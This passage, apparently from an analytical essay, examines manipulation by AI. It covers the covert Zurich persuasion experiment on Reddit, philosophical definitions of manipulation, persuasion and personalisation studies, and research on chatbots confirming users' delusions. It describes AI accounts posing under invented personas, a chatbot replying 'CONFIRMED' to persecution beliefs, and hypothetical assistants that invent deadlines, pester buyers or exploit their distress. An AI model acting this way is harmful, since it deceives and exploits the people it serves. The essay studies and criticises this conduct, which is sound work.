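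According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But a university spokeswoman told Ho that the committee had warned the researchers the study would be exceptionally challenging. It had also advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, though this advice was not binding. After the complaint, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university still told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress.

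Reddit suspended the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers first refused to withhold the results, then agreed not to publish them. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

### When may researchers persuade people in secret?

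Research with human participants normally requires informed consent, meaning that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that consent underpins respect for persons but that high social value can justify deception in research. Ethics committees usually also ask whether the study would be impossible with consent and whether the risk is minimal, which roughly means no greater than the risks of everyday life. They expect researchers to debrief participants afterwards by telling them what really happened and why.

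The Zurich team had a serious case for secrecy. People who know they are in a persuasion experiment, often a paid one, may not react as they would on a forum, and real propagandists do not ask for consent. Kalla's later experiment strengthens this argument, because covert persuasion in everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of an open, assigned conversation. Governments that rely only on the usual survey experiments could therefore badly misjudge the danger. The team could also point out that the posters had asked for counterarguments, and that its accounts added only 10 to 15 comments a day to a forum that receives about 7,000.

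But the need for field experiments does not justify all of them. Kalla studied stealthy persuasion with a custom-built chatbot, without sending fake personas into an existing community. The moderators mention another alternative, OpenAI's test of its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This is a weaker substitute because researchers cannot tell from an old thread whether an unsuspecting author would have changed their mind. Even so, the Zurich team could have compared AI comments with human ones without having any account pose as a rape survivor.

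Critics also disputed that the risk was minimal. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler points to the members' reactions as evidence of harm. In the same article, Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether people will still trust that they aren't debating bots, and whether the forum can work if they don't. A committee that considers the risk to each participant separately can easily overlook this loss of trust, because it affects the whole forum. Debriefing does not undo the loss and may spread it. It also cannot reach everyone who read a comment on a public page and moved on.

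One reader, commenting under the Retraction Watch story, proposes a compromise based on an idea of the ethicist Sissela Bok. When a practice depends on secrecy, we can still ask people to consent to that type of secret in general. The researchers could have asked the forum's members whether they would accept occasional undisclosed tests for research. The reader suspects that most would have said no, which may be true but is hardly a reason not to ask them.

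Several scholars compared the Zurich experiment with Facebook's 2014 emotional contagion study. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how much positive content some users saw in their News Feed to test whether this would affect their own posts, and it did slightly. More than 689,000 people were in the study without knowing it, so it was much the larger intrusion by number of people. Yet Fiesler told The Atlantic that it seemed minor beside the Zurich experiment, which felt far more personal to the people affected. That judgement seems right, because the Zurich accounts answered people individually and lied about who was speaking, whereas Facebook secretly rearranged what users saw.

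Both studies may also have made honest research harder. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that companies cite such scandals when they restrict outside researchers, while continuing to experiment on their own users. The coalition thinks companies are probably already running many unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than university scientists have. It wants regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public by universities and companies alike.

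## Is manipulation a kind of deception?

The Zurich accounts hid that an AI was writing, but they also argued from invented life stories. Some philosophers tie manipulation to tricks like the invented stories rather than to concealment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive. He proposed asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person influenced. The invented midnight deadline in the warranty case is deceptive and goes against the customer's presumed will. A magician's trick is also deceptive, but it doesn't go against the will of an audience that bought tickets to be fooled.

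Claudia Mills (1995) instead defined manipulation by the reasons a manipulator gives. On her account, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The disguise need not involve a false statement. A salesperson may truthfully say that most customers take the warranty, but this is a poor reason to buy it if those customers knew as little about it as the current one does. Mills's account leaves out speakers who neither know nor care whether their reasons are good. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, argues that their talk, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, can also be manipulation.

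Robert Noggle's version, from 1996, is broader. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Deception is the special case that concerns beliefs. This account fits Shakespeare's Iago well, who gives Othello false beliefs but also stirs up his jealousy.

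Anne Barnhill's definition is similar, but she adds that the person must fall short in ways that are typically against their own interest, or probably are in this context. Suppose an assistant exaggerates the risk of losing files to get a buyer to back them up, which is free and will help her. This is manipulation by Noggle's definition but probably not by Barnhill's.

According to Cohen, Noggle also addresses the problem of emotional appeals by asking whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's decision-making. Someone who shows a smoker a diseased lung is normally trying to improve it. An operator that has the assistant describe a dead screen the night before a deadline could be trying to do either, and the buyer can't tell which from the description.

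These philosophers disagree about how to judge what is faulty. Mills and Noggle go by what the influencer regards as a bad reason or a faulty mental state, while others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. Suppose a supplier has wrongly told the shop that half of all laptops fail, and the assistant honestly passes this on. On Mills's account, nobody has manipulated the buyer, although the assistant has given her a very bad reason to spend 120 euros.

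### Tricks without lies, and lies without tricks

People can manipulate others without saying anything false. Cohen describes research on people who ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. They succeed more often if they give a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" works as well as "because I'm in a rush". The first excuse is true, but it gives no reason to let anyone through, since everyone in the queue has to make copies. In another example, someone reports a blunder accurately but names the culprit only at the end, knowing that the listener will by then be furious with somebody else.

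A defender of the trickery view can accept both examples. The photocopier request is a bad reason disguised as a good one, and the late disclosure causes anger at the wrong person. The examples show only that manipulation is not always deception in the narrow sense of causing a false belief.

Cohen also thinks that some lies are not manipulation. A grumpy man, asked whether a street leads to the market, says "No clue!" because the truth might invite another question. He deceives the passer-by but doesn't try to influence how the passer-by thinks or get him to do anything except go away. Whoever invents the midnight deadline, by contrast, is counting on people to stop comparing prices when they feel rushed. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, concludes that deception and manipulation overlap but neither contains the other.

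Pressure is a harder case for the trickery view. Imagine the assistant has given the buyer every figure and disclosed the shop's commission. She declines the warranty, but the assistant asks again after each refusal until she buys it to make the asking stop. She has no false belief and her irritation is appropriate, so the assistant hasn't tricked her, yet many people would say it manipulated her.

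### Pressure as a second kind of manipulation

One response is to treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this approach in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King place the case between rational persuasion and coercion because refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

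This explains the pestering example but not the photocopier example, where hardly anyone is under pressure. The amount of pressure is also a poor guide to where coercion begins. Cohen imagines a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for your shoes. You might find the money harder to resist than the threat, but the threat is coercion and the offer is at most manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

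That suggests an either-or definition like the one Joel Rudinow offered in 1978. He began with influence by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that the manipulator thinks will make the person unable to resist, so his final definition is deception or playing on a supposed weakness. An assistant that repeats its offer because a buyer seems to find it hard to say no would be manipulating her. If it repeats the offer to everyone by default, the case is less clear, although an operator might choose that default because many people eventually give in.

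Either-or definitions cover the cases better than definitions based on trickery or pressure alone, but they don't explain why such different things share a name. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and in a 2025 book that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In his view, trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure gets people to act akratically, or against their own better judgement, as when someone who has decided to stop drinking accepts another glass.

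The buyer who gives in to pestering often fits this description. If she expects ten more minutes of interruptions and pays 120 euros to avoid them, she is paying 720 euros an hour to be left alone, which she would probably regret the next day. But if the warranty cost 2 euros, she would be paying only 12 euros an hour, and giving in might be sensible. In that case, on Noggle's account, the assistant would not have manipulated her by pressure, even if it sent the same messages.

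Cohen makes a similar objection with an example of a family disagreement. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you discuss it, your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you rightly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. You have made no mistake and know exactly what happened, but it still looks like manipulation. Noggle could insist that your partner merely changed your options, as people do whenever they make an offer. That reply would preserve the theory, but it would exclude a case that most people would readily recognise as manipulation.

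### Can manipulation be defined at all?

Cohen concludes that no definition of manipulation will fit. He treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees but don't all share one feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that count include getting into the person's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects and departing from what people expect in the situation. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen argues that people see an influence as manipulation when it looks to them like operating a machine.

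By these features, the midnight deadline is a clear case because it is false, unexpected and designed to make buyers hurry. Open pestering is more borderline. It is unwelcome and may exploit a reluctance to refuse, but it is transparent and requires little insight into the buyer's mind.

This matches how people talk, but it gives a shop or a regulator no test to apply. Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. This seems the better approach for AI systems. A shop can forbid its assistant to invent deadlines or repeat an offer after a refusal without first settling whether both are manipulation.

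### True answers that mislead

Misleading by selection is harder to forbid than lying because every sentence may be accurate. Suppose the assistant tells the buyer, "The warranty costs just 33 cents a day, and a repair costs 300 euros." Both figures are right, since 120 euros a year is about 33 cents a day. But the assistant gives the warranty price per day and the repair price in full. It also omits the 5% failure rate, so the buyer can't work out that the 120-euro warranty saves an average of 15 euros in repairs, or about 4 cents a day. Saying that the warranty costs 33 cents a day and saves an average of 4 cents a day would be just as accurate, but it would sell far fewer warranties.

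The buyer also draws conclusions from what the assistant leaves out. People normally expect an adviser to mention whatever matters most, so she may infer that breakdowns are common enough to justify the price. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) gives a similar example of a politician whose plan will raise everyone's taxes, but who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes". This is true, but it leads listeners to believe that others will not. He also describes a news channel that endlessly reports crimes by members of one group. Each report may be accurate, but together they suggest a crime rate that the channel never states.

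On Noggle's account, quoting the price as 33 cents a day is trickery because it draws attention to a number that matters less than the total price. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) distinguishes the two by how the false belief comes about. On one version of this distinction, deception gives people misleading evidence and lets them reason well from it, while manipulation makes them reason badly. The assistant's sentence may do both. Leaving out the 5% gives the buyer misleading evidence about the risk, and pricing by the day makes it harder for her to compare the price with the repair bill.

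The whole message would pass a fact-check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that rules against manipulation miss cases when they treat accuracy as a sign that nothing is wrong, because fluent, trustworthy-sounding answers can mislead without containing an error.

### Why selection is unavoidable but not always excusable

The assistant cannot tell the buyer everything, because even a short warranty has pages of terms. Whichever fact comes first will probably get more attention. Defenders of nudges similarly argue that if some framing is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately is not manipulation. A nudge steers a choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing their cost much. For example, a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a nudge would be choosing the order to steer the patient's decision.

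People are always subject to some accidental influences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this does not by itself justify using such influences on purpose. In its example, Jones is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Although some bumping was inevitable, that does not excuse Jones for bumping his rival on purpose.

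The argument removes a bad excuse, but it doesn't identify which selections are acceptable. Jones could have stood still and bumped people only by accident, but an operator that has tested two wordings and knows which sells more can't influence sales by accident. It can still choose for a reason other than sales, such as which wording gives buyers a more accurate idea of the risk.

Relevance to the decision also matters. Leaving out the warranty's registration number harms nobody, because no sensible buyer would choose differently on learning it. But the failure rate largely determines whether the warranty is worth its price. An assistant with room for only three numbers should give 120 euros, 300 euros and 5%.

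### What would the buyer think with better information?

Tarsney bases a test for AI statements on this concern with what people would choose if they knew more. He compares people's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have been shown all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move their behaviour further from what they would then endorse.

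Suppose a buyer guesses that 20% of laptops fail. At that rate the warranty would save her 60 euros on average, so she would not buy it. After the message about 33 cents a day, she thinks the rate is 45%, which would raise the average saving to 135 euros, and she buys it. With public reliability data and time to think, she would have settled on 5%. The message moved her estimate from 15 points off to 40 and led her to a purchase she would reject on reflection, so by Tarsney's test it was both deceptive and manipulative for her. A message can also be deceptive by pushing an estimate too far in the right direction. If another buyer starts at 1% and a frightening description takes her to 30%, her error grows from 4 points to 25.

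The test does not depend on whether the AI has beliefs or intentions, a question Tarsney considers too controversial to build a rule on. It applies to pressure as well as trickery. If pestering gets a well-informed buyer to take a warranty she would reject on reflection, the pestering is manipulative, even though no one deceived her.

Tarsney uses people's own reflective judgement as the standard because he does not want developers to decide what is good for users. Under an objective standard, an AI might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. His test would count this as deceptive if people who saw the evidence would endorse a different view of the side effects.

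Tarsney also wants stricter rules for AI than for people. We put up with a carmaker that advertises one safety award and omits a rival's more credible one, because we expect this from advertisers and can discount it. But an AI can tailor such half-truths to millions of people at once, and users may come to trust it as blindly as he says he trusts his navigation app.

Others have proposed instead requiring AI to be truthful and letting users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day's research would change their mind. A laptop buyer, for example, could ask what share of laptops fail. Tarsney replies that people often have no chance to ask, that unwary users won't think to, and that a capable AI could discourage the right questions.

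His test has some awkward results. The buyer who already believes that half of all laptops fail would have bought the warranty anyway, so an assistant that doesn't mention the 5% passes the test because its silence doesn't change her choice. Yet an honest adviser would surely have corrected her. Cohen would object that the test depends only on outcomes. In one of his cases, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice to take a master's degree. He plans to take one too, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of what he does, so he hides his plan by speaking without enthusiasm. Rachel would endorse the result, but Cohen thinks Michael manipulated her.

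Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based only on behaviour include simple, less dangerous forms of deception as well as strategic deception. This objection matters to researchers looking for AI systems that scheme against their developers, but less to the laptop buyer, who loses an average of 105 euros whether or not the assistant misled her strategically.

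The main difficulty is measurement. Evaluators would have to compare people's beliefs and choices before using the AI, after using it, and after studying the question in roughly semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work per model, and developers can easily produce many customised versions of each one. He calls such testing "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Testing a single product looks much more manageable. A shop could compare how many buyers choose the warranty without the assistant, with it, and with all the figures and a day to think.

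For everything else, Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", AI systems trained to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. He cites 2022 research by Saunders and colleagues in which language models found flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. A defensive system could add a line under the offer of 33 cents a day, saying that 5% of laptops fail.

It could do this only if the figure were public. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the internet, but a shop may know the failure rate of its laptops from its own repair records. If it keeps those records private, the buyer would not know the 5% figure even under semi-ideal conditions, and the test might not show that the assistant had hidden anything. Tarsney also suggests requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the prompt behind it, which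 would let buyers see an instruction to leave out the failure rate even if they could not see the rate itself.

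## When does personalisation exploit a weakness?

Even if a shop publishes the failure rate of its laptops, its AI assistant can adapt the offer to each buyer. Adapting to a listener is not suspicious in itself, and Socrates recommends in the *Phaedrus* that speakers study the people they address. A good teacher who notices that a pupil follows football explains averages with goals per match. But a swindler also studies his listener when he notices that a widow misses having someone to talk to, and rings her every evening for a month before he mentions an investment.

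It is better to ask whether the adaptation helps the person see the reasons for and against something than to ask which trait it uses. Loneliness, unlike an interest in football, is a weakness that can make someone easier to influence against her interests, but good teachers take account of weaknesses too. If a pupil panics at fractions, the teacher goes slowly and starts with easy ones, which leaves the pupil calm enough to think. The evening calls tell the widow nothing about the investment and make it awkward for her to ask about it.

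Who gains also matters, though it is less decisive. An adviser's gain is a reason to look closely at the advice, but it does not prove exploitation. Teachers earn a salary, and a shop can profit from a warranty that suits the buyer.

### Kinds of vulnerability

A vulnerability is a lasting or passing condition that makes a person easier to influence against their interests. Cognitive vulnerability affects how well someone can understand or weigh information, whether because of dementia or trouble with percentages. Emotional vulnerability comes from states such as grief, fear or guilt. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. Someone in debt, for example, may think clearly and calmly but still be unable to hold out for a better deal. In practice these types overlap. A student whose only laptop breaks the day before an exam will probably be frightened as well as short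 of time.

Manipulators can also create the weakness they exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists everyday tactics such as making someone feel bad about herself and then presenting a choice as a way to feel better, or making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's.

A relationship with an AI system can create a vulnerability without anyone planning it. Suppose a man talks every night for a year to a companion chatbot, one sold as a friend, partner or confidant. He may come to dread losing it, and the operator could use that dread to sell him a more expensive subscription or to keep him talking when he tries to leave. He might have no other vulnerability that a doctor or regulator would recognise.

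Laws often name vulnerable groups, as the EU's AI Act does, but group membership is a rough guide to who is vulnerable. Many eighty-year-olds, for example, are harder to fool than much younger people. The bioethicist Florencia Luna has proposed asking which situations make a person vulnerable instead of labelling the person. The legal scholar Ryan Calo used her idea to explain what data might allow sellers to do.

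### Finding the weakest moment

Calo argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that a seller with enough data could find the moment when a particular customer is weakest. He begins with a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". Calo imagined targeting one person rather than women in general, as when a doughnut shop waits until a man who is trying not to snack is least able to resist, then texts him. He relied partly on research suggesting that each decision depletes willpower, a theory psychologists have since disputed. But his argument assumes only that people resist less well at some times than at others, and that their data can show when.

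Calo distinguishes digital personalisation from the way good salespeople have always read their customers. A salesperson can do this with only one customer at a time, and knows little beyond what the customer reveals in person. Mass advertising reaches millions but cannot adapt to each of them. Digital sellers can reach millions and adapt to each one, which Calo calls the "systemization of the personal".

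Calo thinks courts and regulators should step in only where the firm's interests clearly diverge from the customer's. He does not object to personalisation such as a website enlarging its text for someone with poor eyesight. His example of diverging interests is a florist that raises its price for a customer because it knows she has just quarrelled with her spouse. He compares such firms to estate agents who act for house buyers. The agent knows how much the client can afford but earns a larger commission if the client pays more, so some jurisdictions require the agent to deal fairly with the client.

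In the fifth version of the warranty case, the assistant brings up the warranty just after the buyer admits she is worried about money. Her worry is relevant to the decision, which makes the case harder than the florist's. Suppose she has 200 euros in savings. Without the warranty, she has a 5% chance of a 300-euro repair that she cannot pay for. With it, she is certain to have only 80 euros left for other emergencies, such as a broken boiler or a dentist's bill. An assistant that explained this would be using her worry to help her think, whereas one that only makes the offer while she is anxious is relying on her anxiety to make the sale.

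The shop earns the same commission in both cases, so divergent interests alone do not distinguish them. Calo's principle is better used to flag conversations where exploitation is likely. Someone still has to check whether the assistant used the buyer's confession to inform her or to hurry her.

### How much does personalisation add?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on how personal data affects persuasion. In it, 900 people debated political and social questions online for ten minutes, against either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated how much they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

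When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher than in debates between people, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. Human opponents who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

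The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal data out-argued people, but leaves open whether the data helped. The original article concluded that the data made GPT-4 much more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in the direct comparison. The corrected odds were 48.7% higher with the data than without, with a margin of error from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

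*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personalisation made language models slightly more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with the models. The researchers tested three ways of personalising the replies: giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personalised conversations, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

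Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 81.2% figure compares a personalised AI with humans, while the 0.43-point figure compares a personalised AI with an unpersonalised one. For the second comparison, Salvi's team had only about 150 debates with each kind of AI, far too few to detect a small effect reliably.

The conversations also differed. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 wrote one or two sentences in each of three rounds, and participants defended a side the researchers had assigned them. They may have revealed little about their own views, which could have made background facts unusually useful. Hackenburg's participants discussed their own opinions for an average of seven turns, so even a model without background data could personalise its replies by responding to what they wrote. This may also be why profiling added so little in the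 Zurich experiment on Reddit, where the AI could read each person's post.

Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, while messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a model tailors messages wrongly for some users, the losses could cancel much of the gain from the others.

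A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.43 points. These experiments also didn't directly test the exploitation of weakness, since being forty or voting Conservative is not a weakness. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests asking which kind of personalisation works and by how much. This question matters more as assistants gain access to better information about users. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that they can now draw on memories of earlier chats and on data from other apps.

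*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what Calo feared. Its 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupils, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

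The difference is striking, but the group was tiny, and the chatbot always received the measurements and the instructions together. It also asked fewer questions when it had both, so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive. The researchers did not test whether it had read people's emotions correctly or found a moment when they were vulnerable.

A chatbot may not need to know much about a user to persuade them if they already trust it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario they knew nothing about beforehand. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant's advice is not personalised.

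### Distress and attachment in real conversations

Experimenters cannot ethically put people into a crisis to see whether a chatbot misleads them, but researchers can look for such cases in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

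Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for distorting the user's beliefs is mild if the chatbot fails to correct a mistaken statistic, for example, and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the resulting rates are rough.

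Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds, in which users hand their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot, was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's own summary, which says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

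The model also rated users on four conditions: vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation; emotional attachment to the chatbot; dependence on it in daily life; and treating it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. As each condition became more severe, potential disempowerment generally became more common. So did signs that it had actually happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written for them. Attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority had the strongest links with these signs.

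These conversations rarely resembled the doughnut shop's text message. When beliefs were at risk, the chatbot usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and it rarely invented things outright. Some users described coincidences as evidence that someone was persecuting them, the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users then returned with larger claims. This is personalisation of a sort, since the chatbot fits its answer to the user's existing belief, but nobody was timing messages to make a sale. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, so training on such ratings could teach a model to please susceptible users in this way.

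Sharma and colleagues call the four conditions "amplifying factors", which implies causation that their data cannot establish. Attachment might make people believe a chatbot too easily, or people might grow attached to a chatbot because it confirms beliefs that everyone around them rejects. A bereavement could also cause both the attachment and the false belief. In addition, the same model rated the user's condition and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so dramatic language could have raised both ratings.

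The transcripts also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years. The team looked at single conversations, so it could not follow a person over time. Experiments that vary the chatbot's behaviour can give better evidence of its effect. Sharma and colleagues cite one from 2025, in which talking to a flattering AI about a real quarrel made people less willing to repair the relationship.

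### Does this treat adults as incapable?

Nearly everyone is sometimes tired, sad or short of money. A critic can object that if this is enough to make someone vulnerable, the word covers almost every customer and implies that none of them can run their own lives. Protection could also do harm, because an assistant that never mentioned the warranty to people with money worries would hide it from some of the few buyers it suits. The assistant would also have to look for signs of distress to decide whom to protect, and that is the information an exploiter wants.

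This is a good objection to rules that restrict what vulnerable people may hear or buy, but a much weaker one to rules that restrict what the seller may do. A shop can forbid its assistant to use a customer's distress as a cue for a sales pitch, and the customer can still ask about the warranty and buy it. Such a rule assumes that she can judge the offer well if the assistant gives her the figures and does not hurry her, so nobody has to decide whether she is competent.

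Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of deference. Their concern is whether it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to act against their own values. They do not aim to "pathologize" deference itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

They make an exception for acute crises, when they think a user's immediate safety should come before empowerment. If someone tells a chatbot that she wants to die, it should steer her firmly towards help even if she has asked it not to. This overrides her judgement for a while, but the danger to her life justifies it. A buyer worried about spending 120 euros is in no such danger, so the assistant should leave the decision to her.

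## Can an AI manipulate without intentions?

When the chatbots that Sharma and colleagues studied confirmed users' delusions, there was no sign that anyone had planned it. Yet Renzo and Noggle, among others, define manipulation partly by what the manipulator is trying to do. On their accounts, those conversations were manipulation only if somebody, or the chatbot itself, had the relevant intention.

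The midnight deadline in the warranty case raises the same difficulty. Suppose nobody at the shop thought of it. Instead, the owner had a program test thousands of sales messages and keep the one that sold the most warranties, which was "available only until midnight". The buyer reads the same lie a dishonest salesperson would have told her, but nobody chose it to deceive her.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two ways a theory of manipulation can require intention. The weaker requirement is that a manipulator can form intentions. The stronger one is that the manipulator has a particular intention, such as to make someone's beliefs or emotions fall short of a norm.

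### People who manipulate without meaning to

The philosopher Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologises for manipulating a friend, but adds that they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it. The apology sounds odd because we expect manipulators to be pursuing some aim. But Baron thinks people can manipulate without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough that they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. A salesman who says whatever closes the sale, without asking himself whether it misleads people, meets that condition.

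Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. A critic can deny that Joan is manipulative, but it is harder to deny that small children can manipulate their parents, which they seem able to do long before they can form complicated intentions.

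These examples count against the stronger requirement but not the weaker one. Joan and the children have minds and want something from other people, so their cases don't show whether a program that wants nothing can manipulate.

### Can a machine be a manipulator?

One view is that only agents manipulate in the full sense. When we call someone manipulative, we usually blame them, and blame seems to make sense only for those who can form intentions. If the shop's owner orders the assistant to invent deadlines, the owner is the manipulator and the assistant is a tool. If nobody ordered it, then according to the encyclopedia, Sven Nyholm would call the influence "manipulation-like", and Jessica Pepp and three colleagues would say the machine manipulates in a looser sense.

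In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and her colleagues discuss a problem for their own "intention-free" approach. In their example, someone triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A theory that ignores intentions therefore needs another way to exclude Daniel's case while including harmful algorithms. One possible way is to consider only "non-accidental" influence, as Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* does. The program kept the midnight deadline because it sold warranties, so the deadline's effect on the buyer was not accidental.

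*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something, and who disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons to do so. Such a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. Klenk compares this with bullshit, whose speaker doesn't care whether it is true. The program that chose the deadline fits the comparison well, since it counted only sales.

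This account requires less intention than Noggle's, but it still requires some. Klenk argues elsewhere that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate users because they do not intend their influence to reveal users' reasons. But a falling rock doesn't intend that either. The account excludes the rock by requiring a manipulator to aim at something, and whether machines have aims is the point in dispute. The account is also very broad. If the plain figures of 120 euros, 300 euros and 5% had sold best, the program would have kept those, still without regard to the buyer's reasons. Most buyers would not call that manipulation, but Klenk could, because he uses the word without implying that anything wrong has happened.

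In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) starts with the person being influenced. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. To show that the manipulator's nature doesn't matter, he imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. Othello's jealousy would still be just as much the product of manipulation. If a bad dream had instead convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his jealousy would be tragic, but nobody would call it manipulated.

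On this account, the buyer has a complaint whether a person or an AI wrote the deadline. The shop owes her the truth about its terms, and she bought the warranty because it told her something false. However, we have to know what a shop owes its customers before we can say whether it manipulated them. It clearly owes them not to lie, but it is harder to say whether it may use a vivid picture of a breakdown to sell a warranty. Lawmakers can also avoid asking whether an AI has intentions, as the EU's AI Act does by covering a system's effect as well as its objective.

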